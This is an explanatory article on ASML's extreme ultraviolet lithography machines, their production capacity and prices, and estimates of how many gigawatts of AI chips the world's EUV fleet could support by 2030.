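# ASML's EUV production capacity as a limit on AI compute growth

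## What does an EUV machine do, and why do AI chips depend on it?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns onto silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Chipmakers use it for the finest details of their most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run large AI models. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that sells EUV machines.

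ASML builds several dozen EUV machines a year, and some analysts think that number will soon limit AI's growth. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, that by 2028 or 2029 ASML will be the tightest constraint on new AI compute (computing power). His argument depends on how many times each piece of silicon has to go through an EUV machine.

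### Printing one layer

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. The factory, or "fab", builds circuits over the whole disc in layers, with transistors (the switches that do the computing) at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, lists seven steps for each layer, one of which is lithography.

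The fab first lays a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor over the wafer, then coats it with photoresist, which changes chemically under light. Inside the lithography machine, light projects a shrunken image of the layer's pattern onto the resist, using optics and a mask that acts as a stencil. With the most common kind of resist, the lit areas become soluble, as Li explains in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (2023). The fab bakes the wafer and develops the resist by washing those areas away, which leaves the pattern as open channels. Reactive gases then etch the film where the channels expose it. Sometimes the fab also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. It then strips off the remaining resist, lays down the next film and repeats the process with another mask.

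The machine exposes the wafer one small area at a time. Patel describes a scan over an area of 26 by 33 millimetres, with the mask sliding one way and the wafer the other. The wafer then shifts and the scan repeats, dozens of times, until the pattern covers the whole wafer. An *EUV pass*, the unit used in the capacity argument, is the full set of scans that prints one layer on one wafer.

Each new pattern also has to line up with the previous one. A wafer goes through dozens of other steps between one EUV layer and the next, and a hole meant to join two wires still has to meet both. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay, and Patel puts the tolerance at around 3 nanometres. Errors in the moving parts add up, so each part has to be more accurate than that, in most cases to within one nanometre. Meanwhile, the stages that carry the mask and the wafer accelerate at roughly nine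 times gravity.

### Why 13.5 nanometres

Wavelength goes a long way towards deciding how fine a pattern the machine can print. The rule is the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest printable feature, λ is the wavelength, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ represents everything else about the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25. Printing finer features therefore requires a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a lower k₁.

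Before EUV, the most advanced lithography machines used 193-nanometre light from argon-fluoride lasers, in the deep ultraviolet (DUV). ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38 nanometres as the smallest feature this light can print. Chipmakers got below that limit with multi-patterning. In its simplest form, they split one dense layer over several masks and print them in turn, so that the lines from one exposure fall between the lines from another. Each extra mask adds another round of coating, exposure, development and etching, and another chance of misalignment.

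A standard EUV machine prints features of 13 nanometres, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. One EUV exposure can therefore replace several DUV exposures on the same layer. The fab needs fewer masks and process steps, and more of its chips work.

The formula also explains why the smallest feature shrank only by a factor of about 3 when the move from DUV to EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14. EUV machines have smaller apertures. To print 38-nanometre features, a DUV machine needs an aperture of at least 1.27, which it achieves with a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, which is why it is called Low-NA. ASML's newer High-NA machine raises the aperture to 0.55 and prints features as small as 8 nanometres. ASML expects it to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027, so for now Low-NA machines handle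 nearly all EUV production.

Much of the effort in developing EUV machines went into producing the light. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide, at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second to make enough light for chip production. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine directs it with mirrors instead of lenses, and the light travels through a vacuum. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, which partly explains why no other company sells such a machine.

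DUV machines still print most of the layers in a chip. Patel gives the example of a wafer at the 3 nm node, one of the most advanced generations of chip manufacturing in use today (node names are labels and do not measure anything on the chip). It needs roughly 70 masks, and so roughly 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which use EUV. ASML says a whole microchip takes 100 rounds or more, but the total matters less here than the EUV share.

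A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, so the number of wafers a machine can handle depends as much on the number of EUV layers per wafer as on the machine's speed. If a future manufacturing process needed 25 EUV layers instead of 20, the same machine at the same speed would handle a fifth fewer wafers.

### From machine to data centre

ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, and rebuilds and tests it in the customer's fab. Patel says this takes many months.

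TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes almost all AI processors. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design AI chips and have TSMC make them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the hardware and economics of AI. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips under variants of TSMC's 5 nm node, and AMD's MI350 and the seventh generation of Google's TPU under the 3 nm node. Chipmakers use EUV machines for the most complex layers at both nodes, so these processors all depend on EUV.

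Technicians test each finished wafer and saw it into dies, the rectangles that each carry one copy of the circuit. A wafer can hold thousands of small chips, but AI dies are so large that a wafer yields only dozens of working ones.

A processor die can do little without memory beside it. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and built to feed data to the processor very quickly. Epoch AI describes HBM as the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it and ship it to TSMC. TSMC then uses a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) to join the processor dies and HBM stacks into one unit through an interposer, a thin connecting layer beneath them.

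The industry sells that unit as an AI chip. The chips go into servers, which are mounted in racks in a data centre. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a one-gigawatt data centre can run at most about a million of them, and fewer because cooling and networking also use power.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic (processor) dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that CoWoS packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment. The HBM must be ready when packaging begins, so its makers must also finish it at least 8 weeks before shipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components gives a shorter lead time for logic, 10 weeks with a range of 8 to 14, counted from the completed wafer. Testing and sawing take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight.

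Neither figure is measured from the EUV passes, most of which happen well before the wafer is complete. ASML says it can take up to six months to turn a silicon wafer into a finished chip. A machine that exposes its first production wafers in January may therefore not add to the world's stock of AI chips until summer, and those chips still need a data centre with power.

### Memory needs the same machines

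Chipmakers first used EUV for processors. Samsung was the first to use it for memory, in 2020, according to TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, and the other DRAM makers followed at different speeds. The industry calls recent DRAM generations 1a, 1b and 1c. SK Hynix started with one EUV layer, used four in 1b and planned five or more for 1c, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, which cites Korean press reports. Samsung planned more than five for its own 1c.

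Micron was the last to adopt EUV. Its 1-beta generation uses none, according to TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip*, which is based on an analysis of the chip itself. Micron's first generation in production with EUV is 1-gamma, which TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* covers.

EUV use also varies across the memory in AI chips. Micron (2025) announced that its HBM4, the generation of HBM meant for AI chips launching in 2026, uses the 1-beta process. TrendForce notes that SK Hynix also builds its HBM4 on the older 1b generation, while Samsung chose 1c. So the DRAM in a Micron HBM4 stack needs no EUV passes, the DRAM in an SK Hynix stack needs about four per wafer, and Samsung's needs more than five. Any calculation that assigns every HBM stack the same number of passes averages over these differences between manufacturers.

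But the average is rising. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, put 1c at around 13% of SK Hynix's DRAM production in the second quarter of 2026 and projected 34% for the fourth. Micron expected 1-gamma to supply most of its DRAM bits by mid-2026, and it plans to use more EUV in the next generation. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects memory makers to keep moving layers from multi-patterned DUV to single EUV exposures.

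In March 2026, SK Hynix said it would buy 11.95 trillion won (about $8 billion) worth of EUV machines by the end of 2027. Reuters called it the largest single order that any ASML customer had publicly disclosed. An analyst at NH Investment & Securities told Reuters that the machines would go to two plants, one of which will make HBM.

An AI chip therefore uses EUV capacity for both its processor dies and its memory. A DRAM wafer needs far fewer EUV passes than a 3 nm wafer, but AI hardware needs more DRAM wafers than processor wafers, about three to one in Patel's figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Memory makers such as SK Hynix compete with TSMC for the same limited supply of EUV machines.

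heise online's *EUV Lithography* names TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron as the main customers for EUV machines. TSMC and Intel use the machines for processors, SK Hynix and Micron for memory, and Samsung for both. Much of what these companies print goes into phones and personal computers, so AI chips share the machines with those products. Export controls by the United States and its allies keep EUV machines out of China, and Epoch AI cites such controls as the reason Huawei's AI chips come from a separate manufacturing chain.

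### The claim

In October 2026, ASML warned that it could not keep up with AI demand, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026). Patel goes further, arguing that by the end of the decade ASML's output will limit how many gigawatts of AI chips the world can add. In March 2026 he put that output at about 70 machines a year, and he estimates that each gigawatt takes about three and a half machines.

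An EUV machine can expose only so many wafers in a year, so the number of machines limits the total number of EUV passes. Every leading-edge wafer needs a set number of passes, so that total limits how many of these wafers can be made. Each wafer holds only so many processor or memory dies, so the number of wafers limits how many AI chips can be made.

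## How many EUV machines can ASML build, and how fast can it build more?

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 Low-NA machines in 2026. It plans to be able to build about 85 Low-NA machines in 2027 and is studying whether it could build 110 in 2028. The 2027 and 2028 figures are for capacity, which has differed a good deal from sales in the past.

| Year | Low-NA sold | High-NA sold | Capacity, as stated by ASML |
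|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | 0 | – |
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | – |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | 90 EUV machines (target set in 2022) |
| 2026 | – | – | about 65 Low-NA |
| 2027 | – | – | about 85 Low-NA (planned) |
| 2028 | – | – | about 110 Low-NA (under study) |

The sales figures are from ASML's annual report (2025), which counts a machine when the company records the revenue from it. The capacity figures for 2026 to 2028 follow from the second-quarter results that ASML (2026) published in July.

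ASML announced the target of 90 at an investor day in 2022. At the time, *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, questioned both whether ASML could ship that many machines and whether customers would want them. ASML sold about half that number in 2025, and the capacity it now plans for 2027 is still below its original target for 2025.

### Why ASML sold so few machines in 2025

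ASML set the target after a shortage at the peak of the Covid boom, when its factories could meet only about half of demand (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). It responded with an expansion that it could activate when needed.

Orders then weakened in 2024, when ASML took €18.9 billion in new orders, less than the €21.8 billion of machines it sold that year. Orders recovered to €28.0 billion in 2025, but almost half came in the fourth quarter, when they rose to €13.2 billion from €5.4 billion in the third (ASML, 2026). EUV machines made up €7.4 billion of the fourth-quarter total, according to eeNews Europe. Customers wait more than a year for an EUV machine, so these orders came too late to raise sales in 2025.

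In ASML's *Financial performance*, chief financial officer Roger Dassen says some customers hesitated to invest in new factories while tariffs threatened to make the equipment more expensive. He also says demand for chips outside AI was fairly weak in the first part of the year, when only a few of ASML's customers were benefiting from AI.

ASML's factories could probably have built more. ASML sold 53 Low-NA machines in 2023, nine more than in 2025, and once the orders arrived it expected to raise output by almost half within a year. But it may not have been able to ship 90. Dassen does not say outright that EUV capacity went unused, and floor space for 90 machines is of little use unless suppliers have made the parts for them. Weak orders are a good explanation for the fall from 53 machines to the low 40s, but they only partly explain the gap to 90.

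### How the plans grew during 2026

In April, Fouquet told ASML's annual meeting that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", as van Gerven reports.

In July ASML said it would raise Low-NA capacity by 30% in 2027, from around 65 machines, and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028. On their call with analysts, ASML's executives gave the resulting totals as about 85 and 110 machines. Some press coverage treated both increases as settled. For instance, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported that ASML would add 30% in each of the two years.

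In Statementdog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Dassen says ASML had nearly enough orders to fill its 2027 capacity. It also had a significant number of orders for 2028, but for fewer than 110 machines. He says ASML was preparing for 110 anyway because customers' forecasts were so strong. He adds that the machines shipped in 2027 would be faster models, so 30% more machines would give customers about 45% more wafer capacity.

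Fouquet said on the same call that both steps would fit into ASML's existing clean rooms, the dust-free halls where it assembles the machines. When an analyst asked whether 85 and 110 machines would be enough to meet demand, he said yes but warned that the demand figures were still changing.

On 8 September ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The plans for 2027 and 2028 rely on existing halls, so the campus is more likely to add machines towards the end of the decade. A week later, Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reported that JPMorgan analysts, after meeting Dassen, said ASML was looking for ways to build more than 110 machines in 2028.

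ASML confirmed in October that the supply it had planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and said it was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase. Some customers had begun asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML gave no new machine count. It plans to update its longer-term outlook on 10 June 2027.

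In three months, ASML went from expecting to meet demand to expecting a shortfall. It hadn't cut its own plans, but its customers had raised their forecasts faster than it had raised its capacity.

ASML has been vaguer about High-NA. In 2022 it wanted capacity to build 20 of these machines a year by 2027 or 2028, and in 2025 it sold four. Fouquet says only that supply will follow demand and that the Low-NA expansion does not take away from High-NA. In July ASML announced that Intel was using High-NA to make some of its processors, which Sterling and Vifflin describe as a first for the technology.

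### Patel's forecast

In March, before the July plan, Patel forecast that ASML would build 80 EUV machines in 2027 and only a little over 100 by 2030, even if its supply chain expanded very aggressively. If ASML reaches 110 in 2028, it will pass his 2030 figure two years early. A straight line between his two forecasts gives about 87 machines in 2028, so ASML's figure is about a quarter higher.

The real gap may be larger, because ASML's capacity figures exclude High-NA machines. Patel doesn't say whether his figures include them. His estimate of about 70 machines for 2026 matches ASML's outlook better if it does include them, since ASML expects about 65 Low-NA machines and has been selling a handful of High-NA ones.

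Patel based his forecast on two reasons, that ASML and its suppliers had not tried to expand much and that expanding would take them a long time once they tried. The first reason was out of date by July, but the second still matters because the figure of 110 is still under study and ASML cannot reach it on its own.

### What sets the pace

Patel divides an EUV machine into four main parts: the light source, the stage that carries the mask, the stage that carries the wafer, and the optics. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers, and Patel puts the number above 10,000 counting the suppliers' own suppliers.

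ASML's only supplier of optics is the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and ASML owns 24.9% of Zeiss SMT's parent. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each machine. Each mirror is coated with many extremely thin layers, and a defect in a layer or an error in the curvature can spoil it. Building 60 machines a year takes roughly 1,000 mirrors, and building 110 would take about 2,000. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work, all so specialised that the company can't quickly train more.

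He also said in March that Zeiss had not tried to expand its production, but Zeiss appears to have at least started investing. The non-current assets of its chip-optics business, which include buildings and equipment, grew from €1.9 billion to €3.1 billion in a year, according to summary figures in ASML's annual report. The summary does not break these assets down further, so it is unclear how much of the increase was for EUV.

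Zeiss also needs to know early how many machines to prepare for. Dassen explained on the July call that in 2025 ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, than customers turned out to want. Deliveries were weak in the first half of 2026 as a result, and ASML expected to deliver about 130 for the year, roughly as many as in 2025, despite booming demand. Too low a forecast for EUV optics would presumably limit EUV deliveries in the same way.

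Some of the quickest gains have come from final assembly. A machine used to spend about 22 weeks in the clean rooms, from the start of production to shipping, and ASML is aiming for 15 to 16, according to figures from its CFO, Roger Dassen, in The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML will save some of that time by testing less before shipment, which Dassen says it can do without hurting quality. It is also converting clean-room space from research and development to production.

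Shorter build times raise output because each place on the assembly floor becomes free sooner. Roughly,

machines per year = build positions × 52 / weeks per machine

If assembly takes 22 weeks, one build position produces about 2.4 machines a year. At 15.5 weeks it produces about 3.4, or 42% more. Two increases of 30% compound to 69%, so faster assembly alone can't take ASML from 65 machines to 110, even on the generous assumption that the 2026 figure of 65 includes none of the time savings. The rest has to come from extra build positions, such as those in the former research space, and suppliers have to deliver 69% more parts in any case.

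Testing less carries some risk. ASML should still find any missed faults when it tests the rebuilt machine in the customer's fab, but finding them at that stage is later and more awkward.

Customers wait more than a year between order and delivery, according to The Next Web. By mid-2026, new customers faced a longer wait because 2027 was nearly fully booked. A company that ordered in July 2026 would probably get its machine in 2028, at least 17 months later, and then need some months more to get it reassembled and running.

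### What a machine costs

Published prices for an EUV machine range from about $200 million to $400 million. ASML's annual report allows a better estimate because it gives revenue and units for each type. Dividing revenue by units gives an average Low-NA price of €172 million in 2023, €187 million in 2024 and €237 million in 2025. The four High-NA machines of 2025 averaged €289 million. At the July 2026 exchange rate, the 2025 averages are about $270 million for Low-NA and $330 million for High-NA.

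Much of the increase in 2025 came from a change of model. Most of the Low-NA machines ASML sold that year could expose 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. That is a 38% increase, while the average price rose by 27%. The comparison is rough because the averages mix old and new models, but it fits Patel's remark that ASML has never raised its prices by more than it improved its machines.

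The full cost to customers was probably somewhat higher than €237 million. ASML upgraded many EUV machines in its customers' fabs in 2025, so it reported a substantial part of its EUV revenue under service and upgrades instead of machine sales.

About $270 million is therefore a reasonable, slightly low figure for a Low-NA machine sold in 2025. The press figure of $200 million fits 2024 better. Patel's range of $300 million to $400 million is forward-looking, with the top figure given as the price in 2028. Prices may well move toward that range. Dassen said in July that the current market gives ASML more room to raise prices, and Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, cites a report that ASML plans increases across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC. Because delivery times are so long, new prices take a while to show up in sales.

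### The risk of building too much

If ASML expands and orders then stop, it is left with idle halls and specialised staff with little to do. The years after 2022 showed how quickly that can happen. ASML was still cautious in 2025, when it cut spending on property, plant and equipment by about a quarter, to €1.6 billion, and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders.

Patel thinks this caution grows along the supply chain. Nvidia plans for slightly less compute than the AI companies want, and some suppliers further down plan for only half. Chipmakers have been through booms and busts of their own. Van Gerven quotes Elon Musk's complaint that Samsung, TSMC and Micron have a maximum rate at which they are "comfortable expanding", well below what he would like.

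ASML has better protection than usual this time. Its customers are signing long-term agreements with their own customers, so they are confident enough to order early. Dassen called it "rare" to have so many orders for 2028 already. ASML usually sells machines under volume purchase agreements of up to five years. At the end of 2025 it had €46.5 billion of committed sales still to deliver, and it collects down payments on future machines.

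But the annual report warns that the terms of these agreements can change, and ASML refunded more in down payments in 2025 than in 2024. Four customers accounted for 61% of its sales in 2025, so if any one of them backed out, ASML would lose a large share of its orders. The July plan also allows for a newcomer, Terafab, the chip factory that Musk is building in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla.

ASML has the orders for 2027, so building 85 machines carries little risk. In July, the case for 110 still rested partly on forecasts, but it looks much safer because customers are asking about 2030. Getting more output from the existing halls is a cheap way to expand, and ASML could slow down again without losing much. The second campus is a bigger risk if demand doesn't last.

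### Rival suppliers

Patel mentions only one possible rival, China, which he says may have some EUV machines of its own by the end of the decade. Building dozens a year would take longer. ASML shipped EUV machines for several years before it reached volume production around 2020.

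## How much AI compute can the world's EUV machines support?

Patel estimates that by 2030 the world's EUV machines could support about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they printed nothing else. The figure depends mostly on how many wafers a machine exposes in an hour, and he assumes about a third of the speed ASML advertises. Past measurements suggest that his assumption is realistic for today's machines, but it is probably too low for those of 2030.

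### The calculation

Patel starts with the number of wafers needed to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips, and estimates that they take about 2 million EUV passes in total. He gives the number of passes per wafer only for the 3 nm node. Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* implies about 14 for the 5 nm node. At that rate, the remaining passes come to nearly five per DRAM wafer.

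| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm | 6,000 | about 14 | 0.1 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 4.8 (implied) | 0.8 million |

Five passes is plausible, since SK Hynix's two latest DRAM generations use four or more.

Patel then assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

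75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Two million passes therefore take about 3.4 machines, which he rounds to three and a half. He values them at $1.2 billion, though at the average 2025 price they would cost about $0.95 billion. The data centre costs about $50 billion, so the machines add up to only about 2% of that, and they can print chips for another gigawatt the next year. Chipmakers could therefore afford to pay far more for them.

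He counts 250 to 300 machines already in fabs and adds ASML's output for each year to 2030, for a total of about 700. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, they could support 200 gigawatts of new chips each year, on top of the chips already running. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity. AI would get less than 200 gigawatts, because it shares the machines with other products.

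### How many wafers does a gigawatt take?

Memory accounts for about 40% of the passes, and its share could grow. One more EUV layer on every DRAM wafer would add 170,000 passes per gigawatt, three times as many as one more layer on every 3 nm wafer would. A gigawatt would take just over three machines if DRAM averaged four layers, and four machines if it averaged seven.

The number of EUV layers on the processor wafers matters less. Live in the Future gives about 25 EUV layers for TSMC's first version of the 3 nm node and 19 for a cheaper later version. This difference changes the number of EUV machines needed per gigawatt by about half a machine.

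The wafer counts are harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used roughly 400,000 wafers for 2025's chips, about 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million made at the 3 to 5 nm nodes. At Patel's rate of 61,000 processor wafers per gigawatt, they would be enough for 6 to 7 gigawatts of chips.

The real figure was probably higher. Patel expects the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Their power use should have grown more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt. If the 20 gigawatts is mostly for AI, the chips sold in 2025 probably drew at least 8 gigawatts, which would mean each gigawatt took at most about 50,000 wafers.

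This check is rough because it compares chip sales with data-centre construction, and 2025's chips with Rubin. It suggests that Patel's wafer count may be somewhat high, but gives no reason to think the count is several times too high.

How much computing a gigawatt supports also depends on the chips. If each new generation does more work per watt, 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030 will compute far more than 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips.

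### Rated speed and real speed

ASML rates its current Low-NA machine, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour. If it ran at that speed 90% of the time, it would make about 1.7 million passes a year, so a gigawatt would take about 1.2 machines. Patel's 700 machines could then support about 600 gigawatts a year instead of 200.

The rating assumes favourable conditions. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a conference presentation by ASML staff, specifies 96 full-size scans per wafer, a clean collector (the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma) and a dose of 30 millijoules of light energy per square centimetre of resist. EUV light delivers relatively few photons for a given dose, so random gaps between them can cause defects. Chipmakers can raise the dose to reduce these defects, but each exposure then takes longer.

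ASML rates an older model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm², or about 21 and 27 seconds per wafer. If exposure time rises in proportion to dose, about 10 seconds of each is fixed overhead, such as swapping and aligning wafers, and each extra mJ/cm² adds about half a second. At 70 mJ/cm², the same machine would process about 74 wafers an hour, almost exactly Patel's figure. The current model is faster, so its throughput would fall that low only at a higher dose.

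Machines also spend time idle or under maintenance. Their average uptime was about 75% in 2019, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, though later reports put it above 90%. Uptime includes time when a machine is ready to run but has no wafers to expose.

Maas and colleagues also give the best available evidence on actual output. By the end of 2021, ASML had shipped 127 machines, and its customers had exposed a cumulative 59 million wafers, counting a wafer again each time it went through a machine. By the end of 2022, the totals were 181 machines and 111 million wafers. Dividing the 52 million exposures in 2022 by the average of 154 machines gives about 340,000 per machine, well below Patel's 590,000.

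That average is probably too low for machines in regular use, because many of the machines shipped in 2022 were still being installed for part of the year. Allowing six months for installation leaves about 127 working machines and raises the average to around 410,000.

Using an earlier version of ASML's data, Chen (2023) estimated in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* that output at the end of 2022 was 904 wafers a day per machine, or fewer than 40 an hour. His two main explanations were that the machines may have run at 120 wafers an hour or more but been idle over 60% of the time, or that very high doses may have slowed them down.

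Idle time probably explains more of the gap between the fleet's actual and rated speeds than high doses do. In 2022, 51 machines each exposed more than half a million wafers, and the fastest averaged over 2,900 a day for a week. They could not have done so if doses were high enough to keep the whole fleet below 40 wafers an hour. In the first quarter of 2023, the fleet exposed about 13 million wafers, no more than its quarterly average in 2022, although it had about 20% more machines, which suggests weak demand for chips. Idle time doesn't explain the whole gap, however, because even the fastest machine reached only about three quarters of the rated speed in its best week.

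| Basis | Passes per machine per year | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet average in 2022 | 340,000 | 5.9 | 120 |
| Patel's assumption | 590,000 | 3.5 | 200 |
| Best week of 2022, kept up all year | 1,060,000 | 1.9 | 370 |
| Rated speed of the NXE:3800E at 90% uptime | 1,730,000 | 1.2 | 610 |

Patel's rate is close to what the busier machines achieved in 2022. Live in the Future attributes a similar planning rule to ASML in 2018, under which one machine can print a single layer on 45,000 wafers a month, or 540,000 a year. In a shortage, chipmakers would leave few machines idle, so the fleet average should rise towards that level. This may already be happening, as ASML attributes part of the growth in its 2025 service sales to some customers using their machines more heavily.

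### The fleet in 2030

Suppose the fleet starts at 275 machines, the midpoint of Patel's range, and ASML adds 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in each of the next three years. The fleet then reaches 755 by the end of 2030, enough for 216 gigawatts a year at Patel's three and a half machines per gigawatt. If ASML's output grows by 30% every year instead, the fleet reaches about 863 machines and 247 gigawatts.

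The starting figure may be a little low. ASML had shipped 181 Low-NA machines by the end of 2022 and recorded sales of another 139 over the next three years, for a total of 320. That total may count some machines twice, because machines shipped by the end of 2022 may have been recorded as sales later, and it may include some of the oldest machines that are no longer used in production. Starting from 320 would add 13 gigawatts to either scenario.

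Both scenarios count machines at the end of 2030, but those that arrive during the year will contribute little to that year's chips. The fleet at the end of 2029 is a better guide to what chipmakers can print in 2030. If output levels off at 110 machines a year, that fleet would be 645 machines, enough for 184 gigawatts. If output keeps growing by 30% a year, it would be about 677, enough for 193 gigawatts. The gap between the scenarios shrinks from 31 gigawatts to 9 because most of the extra machines in the faster-growth scenario arrive in 2030.

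Even if ASML shipped no EUV machines in 2030, its customers would still have enough to support those 184 gigawatts. A full year's output of 110 machines adds only 31 gigawatts. If ASML built 85 machines in 2028 instead of its target of 110, the loss would be about 7 gigawatts a year. Small changes in the speed of the machines already in fabs have as large an effect.

### Faster machines

Patel says he leaves out improvements in throughput to keep the calculation simple, but they have been large. According to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), ASML expected its customers in 2025 to add about 30% more EUV capacity with roughly the same number of new machines as the year before, because the NXE:3800E was much faster than its predecessor.

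The next model, the NXE:3800F, should expose at least 260 wafers an hour and arrive in 2027 or 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A rough estimate of its effect can use these assumptions:

- The existing 275 machines have an average rating of 160 wafers an hour, the speed of the model before the NXE:3800E, and Patel's 75 an hour describes their real output.
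- Machines sold in 2026 have a rating of 220. Those sold in 2027 have a rating of about 245, which fits Dassen's remark that 30% more machines would bring 45% more capacity.
- Machines sold from 2028 to 2030 have a rating of 260.
- Real speed rises in proportion to rated speed.

The average rating of the 755 machines is then about 218, and the fleet could support about 295 gigawatts a year instead of 216. Using the fleet at the end of 2029 to estimate chips made during 2030 gives about 243 gigawatts instead of 184. Faster machines therefore add more than ASML would add by growing 30% a year instead of levelling off at 110 machines.

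The last assumption is the weakest. Fabs may use some of the extra light for higher doses, which would reduce defects but make the gain in speed smaller. They may also need more EUV passes per wafer at later nodes.

ASML's best-known advance, a 1,000-watt light source, will probably arrive too late to matter much by 2030. Its researchers demonstrated the source in February 2026, raising the power from 600 watts. In Reuters' *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips*, an ASML executive says machines should be able to expose about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade. Tom's Hardware describes a slower roadmap, with 300 wafers an hour in 2030 or 2031 and 330 in 2032 or 2033.

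Even if all 110 machines shipped in 2030 could expose 330 wafers an hour, that would add only about 14 gigawatts to the 295. The effect would be much larger in the 2030s, as these machines made up more of the fleet. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML ultimately expects 400 to 500 wafers an hour. Fabs that use high doses should gain the most from brighter light, since exposure takes up more of their time per wafer.

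Upgrades to existing machines add capacity sooner. The first NXE:3800E machines ran at 195 wafers an hour, and ASML upgraded many of them to 220, a 13% gain, in customers' fabs in the first half of 2025, according to ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025). A 10% gain across all 275 existing machines would add as much capacity as about 28 more machines, over 40% of what ASML expects to ship in 2026. ASML offers upgrades for all its EUV models and is developing more, according to Statementdog's summary of the July 2026 call.

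### What High-NA adds

High-NA machines are slower than Low-NA machines on layers that either could print in one exposure. The current High-NA model, the EXE:5200B, exposes at most 175 wafers an hour. High-NA machines save capacity only on layers so fine that a Low-NA machine has to expose them several times.

According to Malik in *The Future Of EUV*, Intel has found that High-NA can replace three exposures with one. A Low-NA machine rated at 220 wafers an hour completes only about 73 an hour on a layer that needs three exposures, so one High-NA machine does the work of about 2.4 Low-NA machines on these layers. The advantage is smaller for large dies, because High-NA optics print only half the usual area in one scan and a large die needs two scans stitched together. With stitching, the High-NA EXE:5200B exposes 135 wafers an hour, which makes it worth about 1.8 Low-NA machines. AI dies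 are among the largest, so 1.8 is the safer estimate for them.

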